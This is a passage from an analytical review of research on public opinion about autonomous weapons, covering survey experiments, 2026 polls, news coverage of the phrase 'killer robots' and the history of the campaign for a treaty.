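The jump from 13 to 61 per cent is very large for a survey experiment. The smaller rise from 7 to 13 per cent suggests that some people assume an autonomous drone will make more mistakes unless told otherwise. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

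About a third of people chose the human pilot even when this meant a much higher risk to civilians. The last rise in the table, from 61 to 66 per cent, was not statistically significant, which might mean that accuracy could not win over the people still opposed. But with about 200 people in each group, the true rise could have been as large as 14 points.

Assurances of accountability made no detectable difference. People who read that officers would be answerable chose the autonomous drone about as often as people who read only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, the 57 per cent who thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone were no less likely than others to choose it, so the result is not explained by a belief that responsibility would be clear anyway. One sentence about accountable officers may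 have been too weak to reassure anyone. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect of 6 percentage points, which would be substantial when only 13 per cent choose the autonomous drone to begin with.

To study dignity, the researchers contacted the original participants again a month later, and 836 responded. The researchers asked them whether "even terrorists should be treated with dignity", whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link weakened when that drone was safer for civilians. Part of the link is almost true by definition, since anyone who thinks only humans should kill humans already has a reason to reject an autonomous weapon. When the researchers asked the 1,037 people in the other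 survey about dignity directly, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones, yet 41 per cent thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical. Many people seem to have a moral objection that they would not express in terms of dignity.

Information about accidents had by far the largest effect in the experiment, even though accidents were the least common of three worries that opponents of the weapons reported in polling. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that the article cites, 66 per cent of opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line" and 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable. In what may be the same poll, 42 per cent of opponents worried about technical failures.

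One explanation is that a scenario can make an autonomous weapon safer but cannot stop it from choosing its own target, which is what moral opponents object to. The autonomous drone chose its own target in every version, so the experiment measured how readily people change their choice when the risk changes, but didn't test how much this feature mattered compared with accidents. The written answers suggest that accidents matter to many people, since most people in the first group who chose the human pilot mentioned something like the danger of misidentifying civilians.

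Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn campaigners that arguments about accidents could fail if the technology improves, and recommend combining them with moral arguments. This advice is sensible, but choosing a drone for one strike is different from voting on a treaty. Someone could pick the safer drone for a strike in Nigeria and still support a ban, perhaps because they fear that other armies would use worse machines or that wars would become easier to start.

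### Other countries and other enemies

The Nigerian scenario involved American respondents and a militant group that few of them would want to protect. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran the four-country survey from the previous section, *Mind over Metal*, in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. The type of enemy had no significant effect, so the high support in earlier experiments was probably not due just to the use of terrorists as targets.

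Overall support was higher in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany. Chinese respondents may trust the technology or their army more, or they may be wary of criticising military policy in a survey. China's government backs only a narrow ban, and these results give little reason to think that public opinion is pushing it towards a broader one.

Campaigners also argue that the weapons dehumanise their targets by reducing people to data. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) distinguishes between treating people as animals, which arouses disgust, and treating them as objects, which produces indifference. He and his colleagues designed an experiment for representative samples of Americans and Israelis to test whether either kind of dehumanisation makes people more willing to support drone strikes. They varied how the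 targets were described or pictured, and whether a human operator or a machine made the decision.

Lushenko's article contains predictions but no results. He expects pictures that turn people into objects to have more influence than words that compare them to animals. If the experiment always pairs pictures with objects and words with animals, as his categories do, it will be hard to know whether the medium or the kind of dehumanisation made the difference. In his earlier studies of drone strikes, the target's skin colour, sex and role had little effect on support. Support was highest when people learned none of these details, perhaps because it is easier to approve of killing someone they know nothing about.

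### Moral objections can depend on outcomes

Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed partly about whether a person who weighs consequences is still using their conscience. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) offer a way to describe such people by separating how strong someone's moral conviction is from whether their concern is the weapon itself or its results. Combining the two gives four kinds of reasoning, illustrated here with invented examples.

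| | Concern about the weapon itself | Concern about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong moral conviction** | "A machine must never decide to kill." | "It is wrong to use whichever weapon kills more civilians." |
| **Weak moral conviction** | "I'd feel uneasy without a pilot." | "It's a waste of money if it doesn't work." |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework with two national surveys in the United States. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents differed in their reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. On their theory, the kind of reasoning behind an attitude affects how stable it is. Better technology could satisfy even a strongly convinced opponent who worries about civilian deaths, but not one who objects to any machine deciding to kill.

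In the drone experiment, the people who switched to the autonomous drone when it endangered fewer civilians may have held a strong moral view all along that armies should spare civilians. If so, their conscience does not condemn autonomous weapons as such, but their switch is no evidence that they lack a conscience or that a survey had talked them out of it. A lawyer relying on the Martens Clause to support a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons would need many people in the top-left box of the table. People in the top-right box would support a rule against inaccurate weapons, or a ban that lasts until the machines are better than soldiers.

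### Aversion to whole categories of weapon

People do reject some weapons more or less as a category. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) tested this in a January 2023 conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults, also recruited through Prolific. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features a computer combines at random. Averaging over thousands of choices shows how much each feature matters when the others are held constant.

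In the scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia, and the US military was considering a strike on a munitions factory. Each proposed strike used nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber weapons. It had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each participant compared ten pairs of strikes, rating both strikes in each pair and choosing one.

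The number of deaths mattered most, and effectiveness mattered too. Even with both held constant, people liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear strikes only 33 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they were indifferent to the type of weapon. When offered a nuclear strike that would probably succeed and a non-nuclear strike that was less likely to, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike.

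Allison and colleagues argue that categories such as "nuclear" work as mental shortcuts that trigger moral intuitions. Some of the aversion may instead come from people's guesses about the consequences. People may take "many" deaths to mean a larger number when the weapon is nuclear, and nuclear weapons also bring radiation and the risk of retaliation, which the scenario did not hold constant. Each name in this experiment refers to a different thing, so the names do not produce a label effect.

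The researchers did not include autonomous weapons, so their place in the ranking is unknown. The popularity of cyber attacks suggests that people have no general dislike of fighting with computers. The 7 per cent figure in the Nigerian scenario does look like an aversion to a category of weapon. But most people set that aversion aside for a modest reduction in civilian risk, whereas three-quarters of people in the conjoint experiment kept theirs even when it meant a less reliable strike. The trade-offs differ, because saving civilians is a better reason to accept a disliked weapon than destroying a factory more reliably. Still, the comparison gives little sign that autonomous weapons already carry a taboo as strong as the one on nuclear weapons.

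### Polls during the Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded broader military access to Anthropic's AI models. The company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and by early March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Several organisations commissioned or ran polls within weeks.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The polling company surveyed another 2,200 in early March for the advocacy group ARI, which published the results as its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone later that month.

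| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% agreed |
| Morning Consult | Policy on AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research but not deploy, 13% no research |
| Morning Consult | The US should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even without deploying them | 71% agreed |
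| ARI | Whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to kill | 57% disagreed, 29% agreed |
| ARI | Requiring a human operator to approve lethal force | 72% supported, 13% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select targets | 51% opposed, 36% supported |

In the first of these polls, 71 per cent of Americans wanted the country to develop AI-controlled weapons, but only 21 per cent wanted to deploy them. A journalist could accurately report either figure. They are consistent because 70 per cent chose either deployment or research without deployment when given those options. The question that produced the 71 per cent figure also included two reasons to agree.

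The two results from ARI are harder to reconcile. A rule that a human must approve every use of lethal force is nearly the same as a rule that AI weapons may never decide alone to kill. Yet 72 per cent supported the first, and only 57 per cent gave the matching answer on the second. One possible cause is that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which would raise both support for the requirement and agreement that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone to kill. The 15-point gap arose within one sample and without any mention of killer robots.

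Quinnipiac University found much weaker opposition, but its question did not specify whether a human would approve the targets the AI selected. Some respondents probably imagined an autonomous weapon and others a decision-support system. Opposition was much higher among people born between 1997 and 2008 (69 per cent) than among those born before 1946 (32 per cent).

Answers followed party lines more closely when a question named the people involved in the dispute. In Morning Consult's poll, 81 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters and asked which side they agreed with. Democrats chose Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 per cent to 4, and Republicans chose Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14. The question was partly about whether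 a company may restrict its customers, so a Republican could back Hegseth and still want human control. Even so, the parties' agreement on human control might not last if a treaty became identified with one of them.

No pollster asked the same question before and after the dispute, so it is impossible to tell whether the dispute changed opinion of the weapons. Many people may not have noticed it, since 56 per cent of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about it.

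### Does content matter more than the name?

Information about risk moved the choice of drone by nearly 50 points, while Carpenter's data rule out an effect of much more than 7 points for the name. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for part of this gap, so the gap alone does not show that people respond to substance and not to labels.

One difference between the experiments is how much they changed what people read. Carpenter changed a word or two in questions that already described the weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told people, as an established fact, that one drone was less likely to hit civilians. Outside a survey, someone would usually dispute such a claim, and no army has published figures that would settle it. But people may read "killer robots" in headlines for years. The experiments therefore probably overstate the influence of risk information, and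 may understate the influence of a name that people meet repeatedly.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Carpenter asked how people felt about the weapons and whether they supported a campaign, while the drone experiment made everyone choose between two drones. If most people narrowly prefer the human pilot when the risks are equal, a small advantage for the other drone could reverse their choice, even if their ratings of the two drones barely changed. The same information might have shifted support for a treaty by far less than 50 points.

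The uncertainty is greater because the drone experiment took place nine years after Carpenter's survey and sampled people who regularly take online surveys.

The evidence supports only the claim that people respond strongly to some facts, above all to civilian deaths and probably also to the safety of their own troops and the behaviour of rivals. Two other facts, the presence of an accountable officer and the type of enemy, had no detectable effect, though the null result on accountability is about as imprecise as Carpenter's null result on the name.

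A fair comparison would vary the name and the risk in the same survey and ask everyone about both the drones and a treaty. The roughly 8,600 people needed to detect a 3-point effect of the name would be enough to test both effects, because each person would contribute to both comparisons. Testing whether the name changes the effect of the information by 3 points would take four times as many people, because comparing two differences doubles the standard error.

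## How do news media use the phrase "killer robots"?

Autonomous weapons were a minor theme in American coverage of AI between 2012 and 2020, and their share of that coverage shrank after 2015. However, the main study of this period counted articles on the subject, not uses of the phrase "killer robots". In Japan, almost half of the articles on these weapons in three national newspapers contained "killer robot", yet few of the papers' editorials called for a ban. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, headlines containing the phrase gave differing accounts of the same result, ranging from an agreement to a failure.

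### A count of American articles

The largest of these counts is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Of these, 3,207 (2.6 per cent) contained at least one of the four recurring themes it looked for, which it calls frames. Most of the rest were about companies and products.

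| Theme | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| A world without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The killer-robots theme peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition theme. By 2020 it was the least common of the four themes. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early concerns about military AI may have become less prominent.

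If 96 of the 480 articles appeared in 2020, the theme appeared twice as often that year as in an average earlier year, since the previous eight years had 384 articles, or 48 a year. Its share still fell because coverage of AI grew much faster. The published percentages imply about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, nearly half the total for all nine years. Some of this growth may come from changes in the database, which includes certain outlets only in 2020. The researchers did not adjust for such changes.

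Press releases also partly explain the lead of the competition theme. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 per cent of the AI articles, including 509 on competition but only 36 on killer robots. Without them, articles on competition outnumber those on killer robots by 2.7 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1.

Competition was a more common theme than killer robots overall, but some newspapers and magazines used the killer-robots theme more often. The New York Times was one of them, and it published a quarter of all the killer-robots articles.

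| Source | Killer robots | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 121 | 105 |
| CNN | 55 | 119 |
| Forbes | 43 | 230 |
| PR Newswire | 27 | 380 |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 17 | 10 |
| Slate | 16 | 7 |

The database did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal, so the pattern might differ in those papers. Because the competition theme also covered business rivalry, the totals are not a comparison of two military risks.

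### What the search measured

The main limit of the study is that "killer robots" was only one of more than a dozen search terms for the theme of that name. An article counted if it mentioned AI along with, for example, "autonomous weapons", "human control", "laws of war", "existential risk" or the full name of the CCW. It also counted if "ban" or "prohibition" appeared close to a mention of AI. A report on the Geneva talks would therefore count even if the journalist had avoided the phrase "killer robots", and an article about banning AI in some civilian use might count too. Because the study measures coverage of a subject, its totals can't show whether journalists came to prefer one name over another.

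The search also left out articles that never mentioned AI. In 2013, a journalist could easily write about killer robots by comparing them with drones, without mentioning AI. If journalists gradually began to describe the same weapons as AI, the search would have counted more articles even if coverage of the weapons stayed constant. This could have shifted the date of the peak.

Imbrie and colleagues checked for missed articles by reading 250 of the roughly 122,000 in which the search had found no theme. They considered six of the 250, or 2.4 per cent, to be errors. At that rate, the search missed about 2,900 articles, almost as many as it found. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from 1,300 to 6,300. The missed articles could belong to any of the four themes, so the effect on the killer-robots total is unknown. The trend over time is more reliable than the totals,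 provided that the search missed a similar proportion each year.

### Who brought in the science fiction?

In a footnote to Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter wrote that the media and independent bloggers did most of the "sci-fi framing", not the campaigners whom critics accused of scaring people with films. She promised to show this in later posts. In another post on the blog, she says news coverage often refers to *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *RoboCop*, but she gives no figures for journalists or campaigners.

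The campaign helped to spread the phrase, since "killer robots" is in its name and campaigners told Carpenter they meant it for journalists. Carpenter's claim, however, is about the film references that came with the phrase.

Journalists can make a warning more vivid, as an example from Imbrie and colleagues shows. CNN ran the headline "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots", but in the sentence it quoted, General Paul Selva had warned of "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". The headline writer probably added "killer".

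Film references may have been less common in print than Carpenter's examples suggest. Imbrie and colleagues did not use "terminator" as a search term because it returned too many irrelevant articles, but they found the word in 71 of the 480 killer-robots articles, or about 15 per cent. This count would miss any article that had a Terminator-style picture but didn't name the film.

Campaigners and officials used science fiction too. Carpenter's footnote appears in a post about a satirical video by Tom Malinowski, who had been Washington director of Human Rights Watch, the organisation leading the campaign. Carpenter did not count the video as campaign material because Malinowski had made it in a personal capacity, so her conclusion depends partly on who counts as a campaigner.

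*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), a collection of essays on how people imagine these weapons, contains clearer evidence from Japan. In one chapter, Bernhard Seidl describes a booklet that the Association for Aid and Relief, a member of the campaign, produced for schools. Its cover shows a humanoid robot with red eyes and a smoking gun. But Japan's defence ministry also used a humanoid robot to illustrate a column on unmanned vehicles in its 2014 white paper. The column's only picture was of Atlas, made by Boston Dynamics, with its arms raised, although the text barely mentioned humanoid robots.

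Seidl also quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that someone mentions the Terminator in nine out of ten serious conversations about autonomous weapons. If officials and diplomats talk like this among themselves, journalists may sometimes be repeating their sources.

In 2017, supporters of a ban made "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. It premiered at a side event of the UN talks and went viral. Imbrie and colleagues suggest it could explain a small rise in the killer-robots theme that year.

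The film "Slaughterbots" is only one possible cause. In 2017, the governments' expert group also began its work, and scientists signed an open letter calling for a ban. Yearly totals are too coarse to separate the effects of these events. "Slaughterbots" was also one of the search terms, so any article that mentioned both the film and AI was counted, even if the film led to no wider interest in the weapons. The film was fiction, but it was closer to existing technology than the Terminator is, because small armed drones were already in use.

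Carpenter may have been right about American coverage in 2013, but examples alone cannot show that. A fair test would compare how often campaigners and journalists referred to science fiction, in words and pictures, during the same months. Her claim is not true everywhere, since campaigners in Japan used science fiction imagery themselves.

### Ten years of Japanese newspapers

Seidl's chapter comes closer than the CSET study to measuring use of the phrase. He searched the digital archives of the Yomiuri, Asahi and Mainichi newspapers for 2013 to April 2023 and found only 171 relevant articles, fewer than six per newspaper per year.

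"Satsujin robotto", the Japanese for "killer robot", appeared in almost half of the Japanese news articles studied. Journalists used the phrase without quotation marks or brackets in three-quarters of the sentences that contained it. It was less common in headlines, 13 per cent of which contained it, while 30 per cent contained a more formal name for the weapons.

The phrase already existed in Japanese, mostly for evil robots in comics and films. Seidl thinks it probably entered the debate on weapons through translations of campaign material. A campaign can apparently spread its vocabulary without getting much coverage itself. Non-governmental organisations appeared in only 19 per cent of the newspaper articles, usually unnamed, and none of the articles covered the Japanese groups or their events.

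Seidl suggests that frequent use of the phrase may be a sign of a critical debate. The editorials, which made up about 15 per cent of the articles, partly support this. Many criticised the government as too passive and wanted strict rules. But although the newspapers regularly printed the campaign's phrase, only a handful of editorials called for a ban, the campaign's central demand.

Events seem to have influenced the amount of coverage more than vocabulary did. About half of the articles from 2013 and 2014 were about the first UN meeting on the subject. In the first year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, the newspapers published 22 articles linking autonomous weapons to the war, 13 per cent of the ten-year total. Seidl found that reports naming real drone models and their manufacturers had begun to replace reports about imaginary robots.

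About a third of all the articles mentioned science fiction, most prominently the Terminator. Several contrasted the Terminator with Tetsuwan Atomu (Astro Boy), a comic-book robot who protects people. Some journalists inferred that the Japanese see robots as friends while Westerners see them as enemies. Seidl notes that there is little evidence that the Japanese are especially fond of robots in real life.

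### What people remember from fiction

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) tested whether stories from English-language fiction are familiar in other cultures. In December 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. They described four kinds of story and asked which ones people knew. In the "dominance" story, AI provides smarter weapons that can attack and protect people. In the "uprising" story, a malevolent machine intelligence overthrows its creators, as in *The Terminator*. The other two were about machines as companions and what it means to be human.

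Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one people most often said had influenced their thinking. Uprising came second for influence everywhere except Japan, where few people chose it and 34 per cent said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents also named other works, mainly Indian films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan discuss the Indian answers at greater length in Bächle and Bareis's book, but their discussion uses the same survey, so it is not separate confirmation.

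The researchers also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57 per cent said yes, compared with 51 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in France. In Japan 51 per cent were unsure. But when asked to explain how, 42 per cent of Americans and at least half of the people in each of the other countries wrote that they did not know. The percentages therefore show whether people believe popular culture influenced them more than whether it did.

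Many of the written answers in the survey by Bode and colleagues were about malicious people or faulty technology rather than machines with plans of their own. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed". They asked about films, books and games, so the survey didn't measure what people learn from the news. Still, the results suggest that readers in different countries may imagine different things when they see "killer robots" in a headline.

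### One outcome, many headlines

On 21 November 2026, the states at the Geneva conference agreed to spend two years drafting rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Sixteen headlines about this result show how much freedom editors have in choosing their words. Most of these headlines were found by searching for "killer robots", so they can't be used to estimate how common the phrase was.

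Several outlets used reports from Agence France-Presse (AFP) but chose very different headlines. In Luxembourg, Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) reported an agreement that might lead to international rules on "killer robots", while RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) reported that talks on "autonomous weapons" had ended without an agreement. AFP also supplied The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) and Al Bayan's *العالم يتحرّك لكبح "الروبوتات القاتلة"* ("The world moves to curb 'killer robots'", 2026).

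Headlines for the Associated Press story also varied. ABC News ran it as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and BNN Bloomberg ran it as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The headline of Noovo Info's version for French-speaking Canadians, *L'ONU adopte une entente limitée sur l'utilisation de l'IA dans l'armement* (2026), refers to a "limited agreement" on AI in weaponry and doesn't mention robots. The summary on the same page does mention "robots tueurs" ("killer robots") and describes the efforts to set strict rules as a failure.

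Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) were fairly positive. Others emphasised what was missing, including The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* and Rhein-Zeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), whose full headline calls the result a "minimal consensus". In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) reported for the technology site The Next Web that the UN had put off the rules. In *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, Loupia (2026) blamed Russia for blocking a treaty. The bleakest headlines came from the Swiss weekly WOZ, whose *Killerroboter* (2026) continues "nobody is stopping them", and a small AI news site, which published *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No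 Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026).

| Result according to the headline | Headlines with "killer robots" | Headlines with another name |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or progress | Al Bayan, The Brussels Times, Farge, Le Quotidien, The New Indian Express | Noovo Info |
| More talks or delay | ABC News, BNN Bloomberg, Stanciuc | – |
| Little or no success | The Jerusalem Post, Loupia, Rhein-Zeitung, WOZ | JURIST, RTL Lëtzebuerg |
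| Collapse | – | Mills |

Outlets that wrote "killer robots" disagreed about whether the conference had succeeded, and so did the four that avoided the phrase. Most of the differences reflect what editors compared the result with. The result was progress after 13 years of talks that had produced no mandate to draft rules, but a failure compared with the binding treaty that many states wanted. The word "collapse" is harder to defend, because the states adopted a text and will continue to meet.

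The use of quotation marks varied partly by language. Euronews published the same preview of the conference in several languages, with quotation marks around the phrase in English and French (*Conférence de l'ONU à Genève*, 2026) but not in German (*UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet über Verhandlungen zu Killerrobotern*, 2026). Quotation marks can signal that the phrase belongs to someone else. German editors may see less need for them because "Killerroboter" is a single compound word that looks like an ordinary noun. The Associated Press, however, omitted them in English.

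The pictures also no longer showed the Terminator. Farge's article appeared with a photograph of campaigners protesting in Berlin in 2019, and Stanciuc's with flags outside the UN building. BNN Bloomberg and Noovo Info used a photograph of a Ukrainian long-range attack drone. A real drone is a better guide to current weapons than a film robot, but it can also mislead. The caption doesn't indicate whether this drone can choose its own target, so readers may conclude that every armed drone is a killer robot.

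### Attention is not opinion

Article counts are reasonable evidence of how much attention journalists pay to a subject, but the choice of measure matters. Imbrie and colleagues' figures show a falling share of AI coverage but a rising number of articles. The share is relevant if autonomous weapons compete with other AI stories for space, while the number is more relevant to whether an interested reader, or a minister's press office, would come across the subject. Neither measure distinguishes a front-page investigation from a passing mention or accounts for how many people read each article.

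Public opinion does not necessarily follow media attention. Carpenter found that 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, and the figure was again 55 per cent in a 2020 Ipsos poll that Bode and colleagues cite. Between the two polls, the theme's share of AI coverage peaked and then fell to the lowest of the four. The polls asked different questions, and opposition could have risen and fallen between them, but the results don't suggest that it faded along with the theme's share of the news.

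Japan is another reason for caution. The Terminator was the most prominent fictional reference in Japanese newspaper articles on these weapons, but few Japanese respondents said that the story of a machine uprising had influenced them. There were so few articles that most respondents may never have read them.

Researchers could test the effect of headlines more directly by taking one news agency report, as the two Luxembourg outlets did, and randomly assigning readers to see it under different headlines. The headlines could vary the name of the weapons separately from the verdict on the talks. Researchers could then ask readers whether they want a treaty and whether they think one is still possible.

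## Has the name helped or hurt the campaign for a treaty?

The name "killer robots" probably helped campaigners get autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda within a year, but it later made it easy for officials to belittle the subject. Neither effect explains why there is still no treaty. The three earlier bans covered weapons that were easier to define or that armies could more easily give up, and governments negotiated two of them outside the CCW so that no single state could block them.

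### Choosing the name

Human Rights Watch made the phrase "killer robots" prominent, though it did not coin it. In November 2012 the organisation and a Harvard Law School clinic published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The press release, which Common Dreams republished as *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), had the phrase in its headline. The text called for governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and said that people sometimes called them killer robots.

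Journalists took up the theme the same day. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), a news story, began with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission from their human handlers". Its photograph showed the X-47B, a US Navy test drone that looks nothing like a film robot.

Campaigners could have chosen a less dramatic name. Academics had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009, and in 2012 the British group Article 36 published a statement titled "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots". But a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched in April 2013 called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

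In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) describe the name as an attempt to convey "a simple and dramatic message". The name also invited comparisons with films. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended key campaign events to explore how science fiction affects real politics. In principle, people who disagree about a ban could find it easier to talk if they have seen the same films, but a diplomat who associates a weapon with fiction may see less reason to write rules for it.

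Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how people use film references with each other, but they can't establish whether the references changed any government's position. Carpenter's article also covers only the campaign's first years.

### A fast start at the UN

The campaign got results quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in May 2013, a month after the launch, the UN investigator Christof Heyns called on countries to suspend work on the weapons. In November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the CCW. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments almost unanimously credit civil society with putting the subject on the UN's arms control agenda.

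ICRAC had raised similar concerns since 2009, mostly among academics, and had gained little political attention. This contrast is not good evidence for the power of a vivid name, because Human Rights Watch joined the cause at the same time. Rosert and Sauer describe Human Rights Watch as a "gatekeeper", an organisation so influential that its choice of causes largely decides which ones get attention. They note that earlier work by Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on small arms led to talks on new rules, while the two organisations neglected depleted uranium and no such talks followed. "Small arms" and "depleted uranium" are equally dry names, so a gatekeeper's backing can apparently matter without a frightening phrase.

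Officials also dropped the phrase "killer robots" as they took up the subject. Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robots", and governments settled on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Any diplomats embarrassed by the original phrase could discuss the weapons without using it.

Support for a ban then grew slowly. Solovyeva and Hynek's *When stigmatization does not work* (2023) lists the states that had called for a complete ban by 2019, including the Holy See and Palestine.

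| Year | New calls for a ban | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 4 | 5 |
| 2015 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 10 | 19 |
| 2017 | 3 | 22 |
| 2018 | 5 | 27 |
| 2019 | 2 | 29 |

Rosert and Sauer count 30 supporters, probably because China called in 2018 for a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them. Most of the 30 were in the Global South, and Austria was the only European Union member among them. The campaign had the same name throughout, so the name cannot explain why ten states joined in 2016 and only two in 2019.

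The campaign's count of 98 states in November 2026 uses a looser measure. JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument", which commits a government to much less than calling for a ban does. The count therefore does not show that support has tripled since 2020.

The campaign's position also changed while the name stayed the same. Solovyeva and Hynek quote its 2013 launch statement, which opposed "weapons that operate on their own without human supervision". By 2021 its guide for policymakers described systems that can apply force for a period after activation without further human approval. Sensors in these systems determine the exact target, time and place of the attack. The newer definition omits "fully" and clearly covers some existing weapons, such as the Harpy.

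In 2026 Stop Killer Robots summarised its policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force", but its petition still asked for "a treaty banning killer robots". Campaigners seem to keep the vivid phrase for the public and use more exact wording with officials. Human Rights Watch now uses both "killer robots" and the more neutral "autonomous weapons" in headlines. It chose the second for its preview of the November conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

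The name did not stop the campaign from becoming more precise or finding more allies. There is much less evidence that the name caused the later growth in support. By 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and their lobbying would probably have won over some governments whatever the campaign was called.

### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Rosert and Sauer are sympathetic critics, and Sauer belongs to ICRAC, which helped found the campaign. The two call the term "killer robots" a "double-edged sword", because it conveys a serious threat in two words but also makes the weapons sound like science fiction. Opponents of a ban can then dismiss the talks as premature speculation about weapons that do not exist.

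However, the campaigners' more sober language invited the same reply. Human Rights Watch's 2012 press release called the machines "future weapons", and the *Losing Humanity* summary on the campaign's website cites predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Asking for a "pre-emptive" ban on "fully autonomous" weapons also implies that they don't exist yet, but Rosert and Sauer think the Harpy already qualifies as fully autonomous. A different nickname would have done little to change the impression that these weapons were still to come without a different definition.

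Rosert and Sauer mainly criticize the campaign for copying the successful one against landmines. Landmines cannot distinguish soldiers from children, and campaigners made the same charge against autonomous weapons. But better sensors and software could weaken that charge for autonomous weapons in a way that is not possible for ordinary landmines. Rosert and Sauer would instead rest the case on human dignity, arguing that no machine should make life-and-death decisions, however accurate it is. They also object to treating autonomy as a category of weapon rather than a function, and so recommend asking for a legal requirement of human control. That objection applies equally to the official name, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

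An argument from dignity would still hold if the technology improved, but its public appeal is uncertain. Rosert and Sauer expect people to react more strongly to it. In the drone experiment described earlier, however, most people switched to the autonomous drone once it endangered fewer civilians, and about a third did not. A campaign based on dignity might therefore attract fewer supporters but lose fewer of them as the weapons improve.

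Campaigners and their allies have since moved towards asking for human control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the November conference, told states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". This was close to what Rosert and Sauer had recommended, but it did not win over the United States or Russia.

### Too many voices and too many fears

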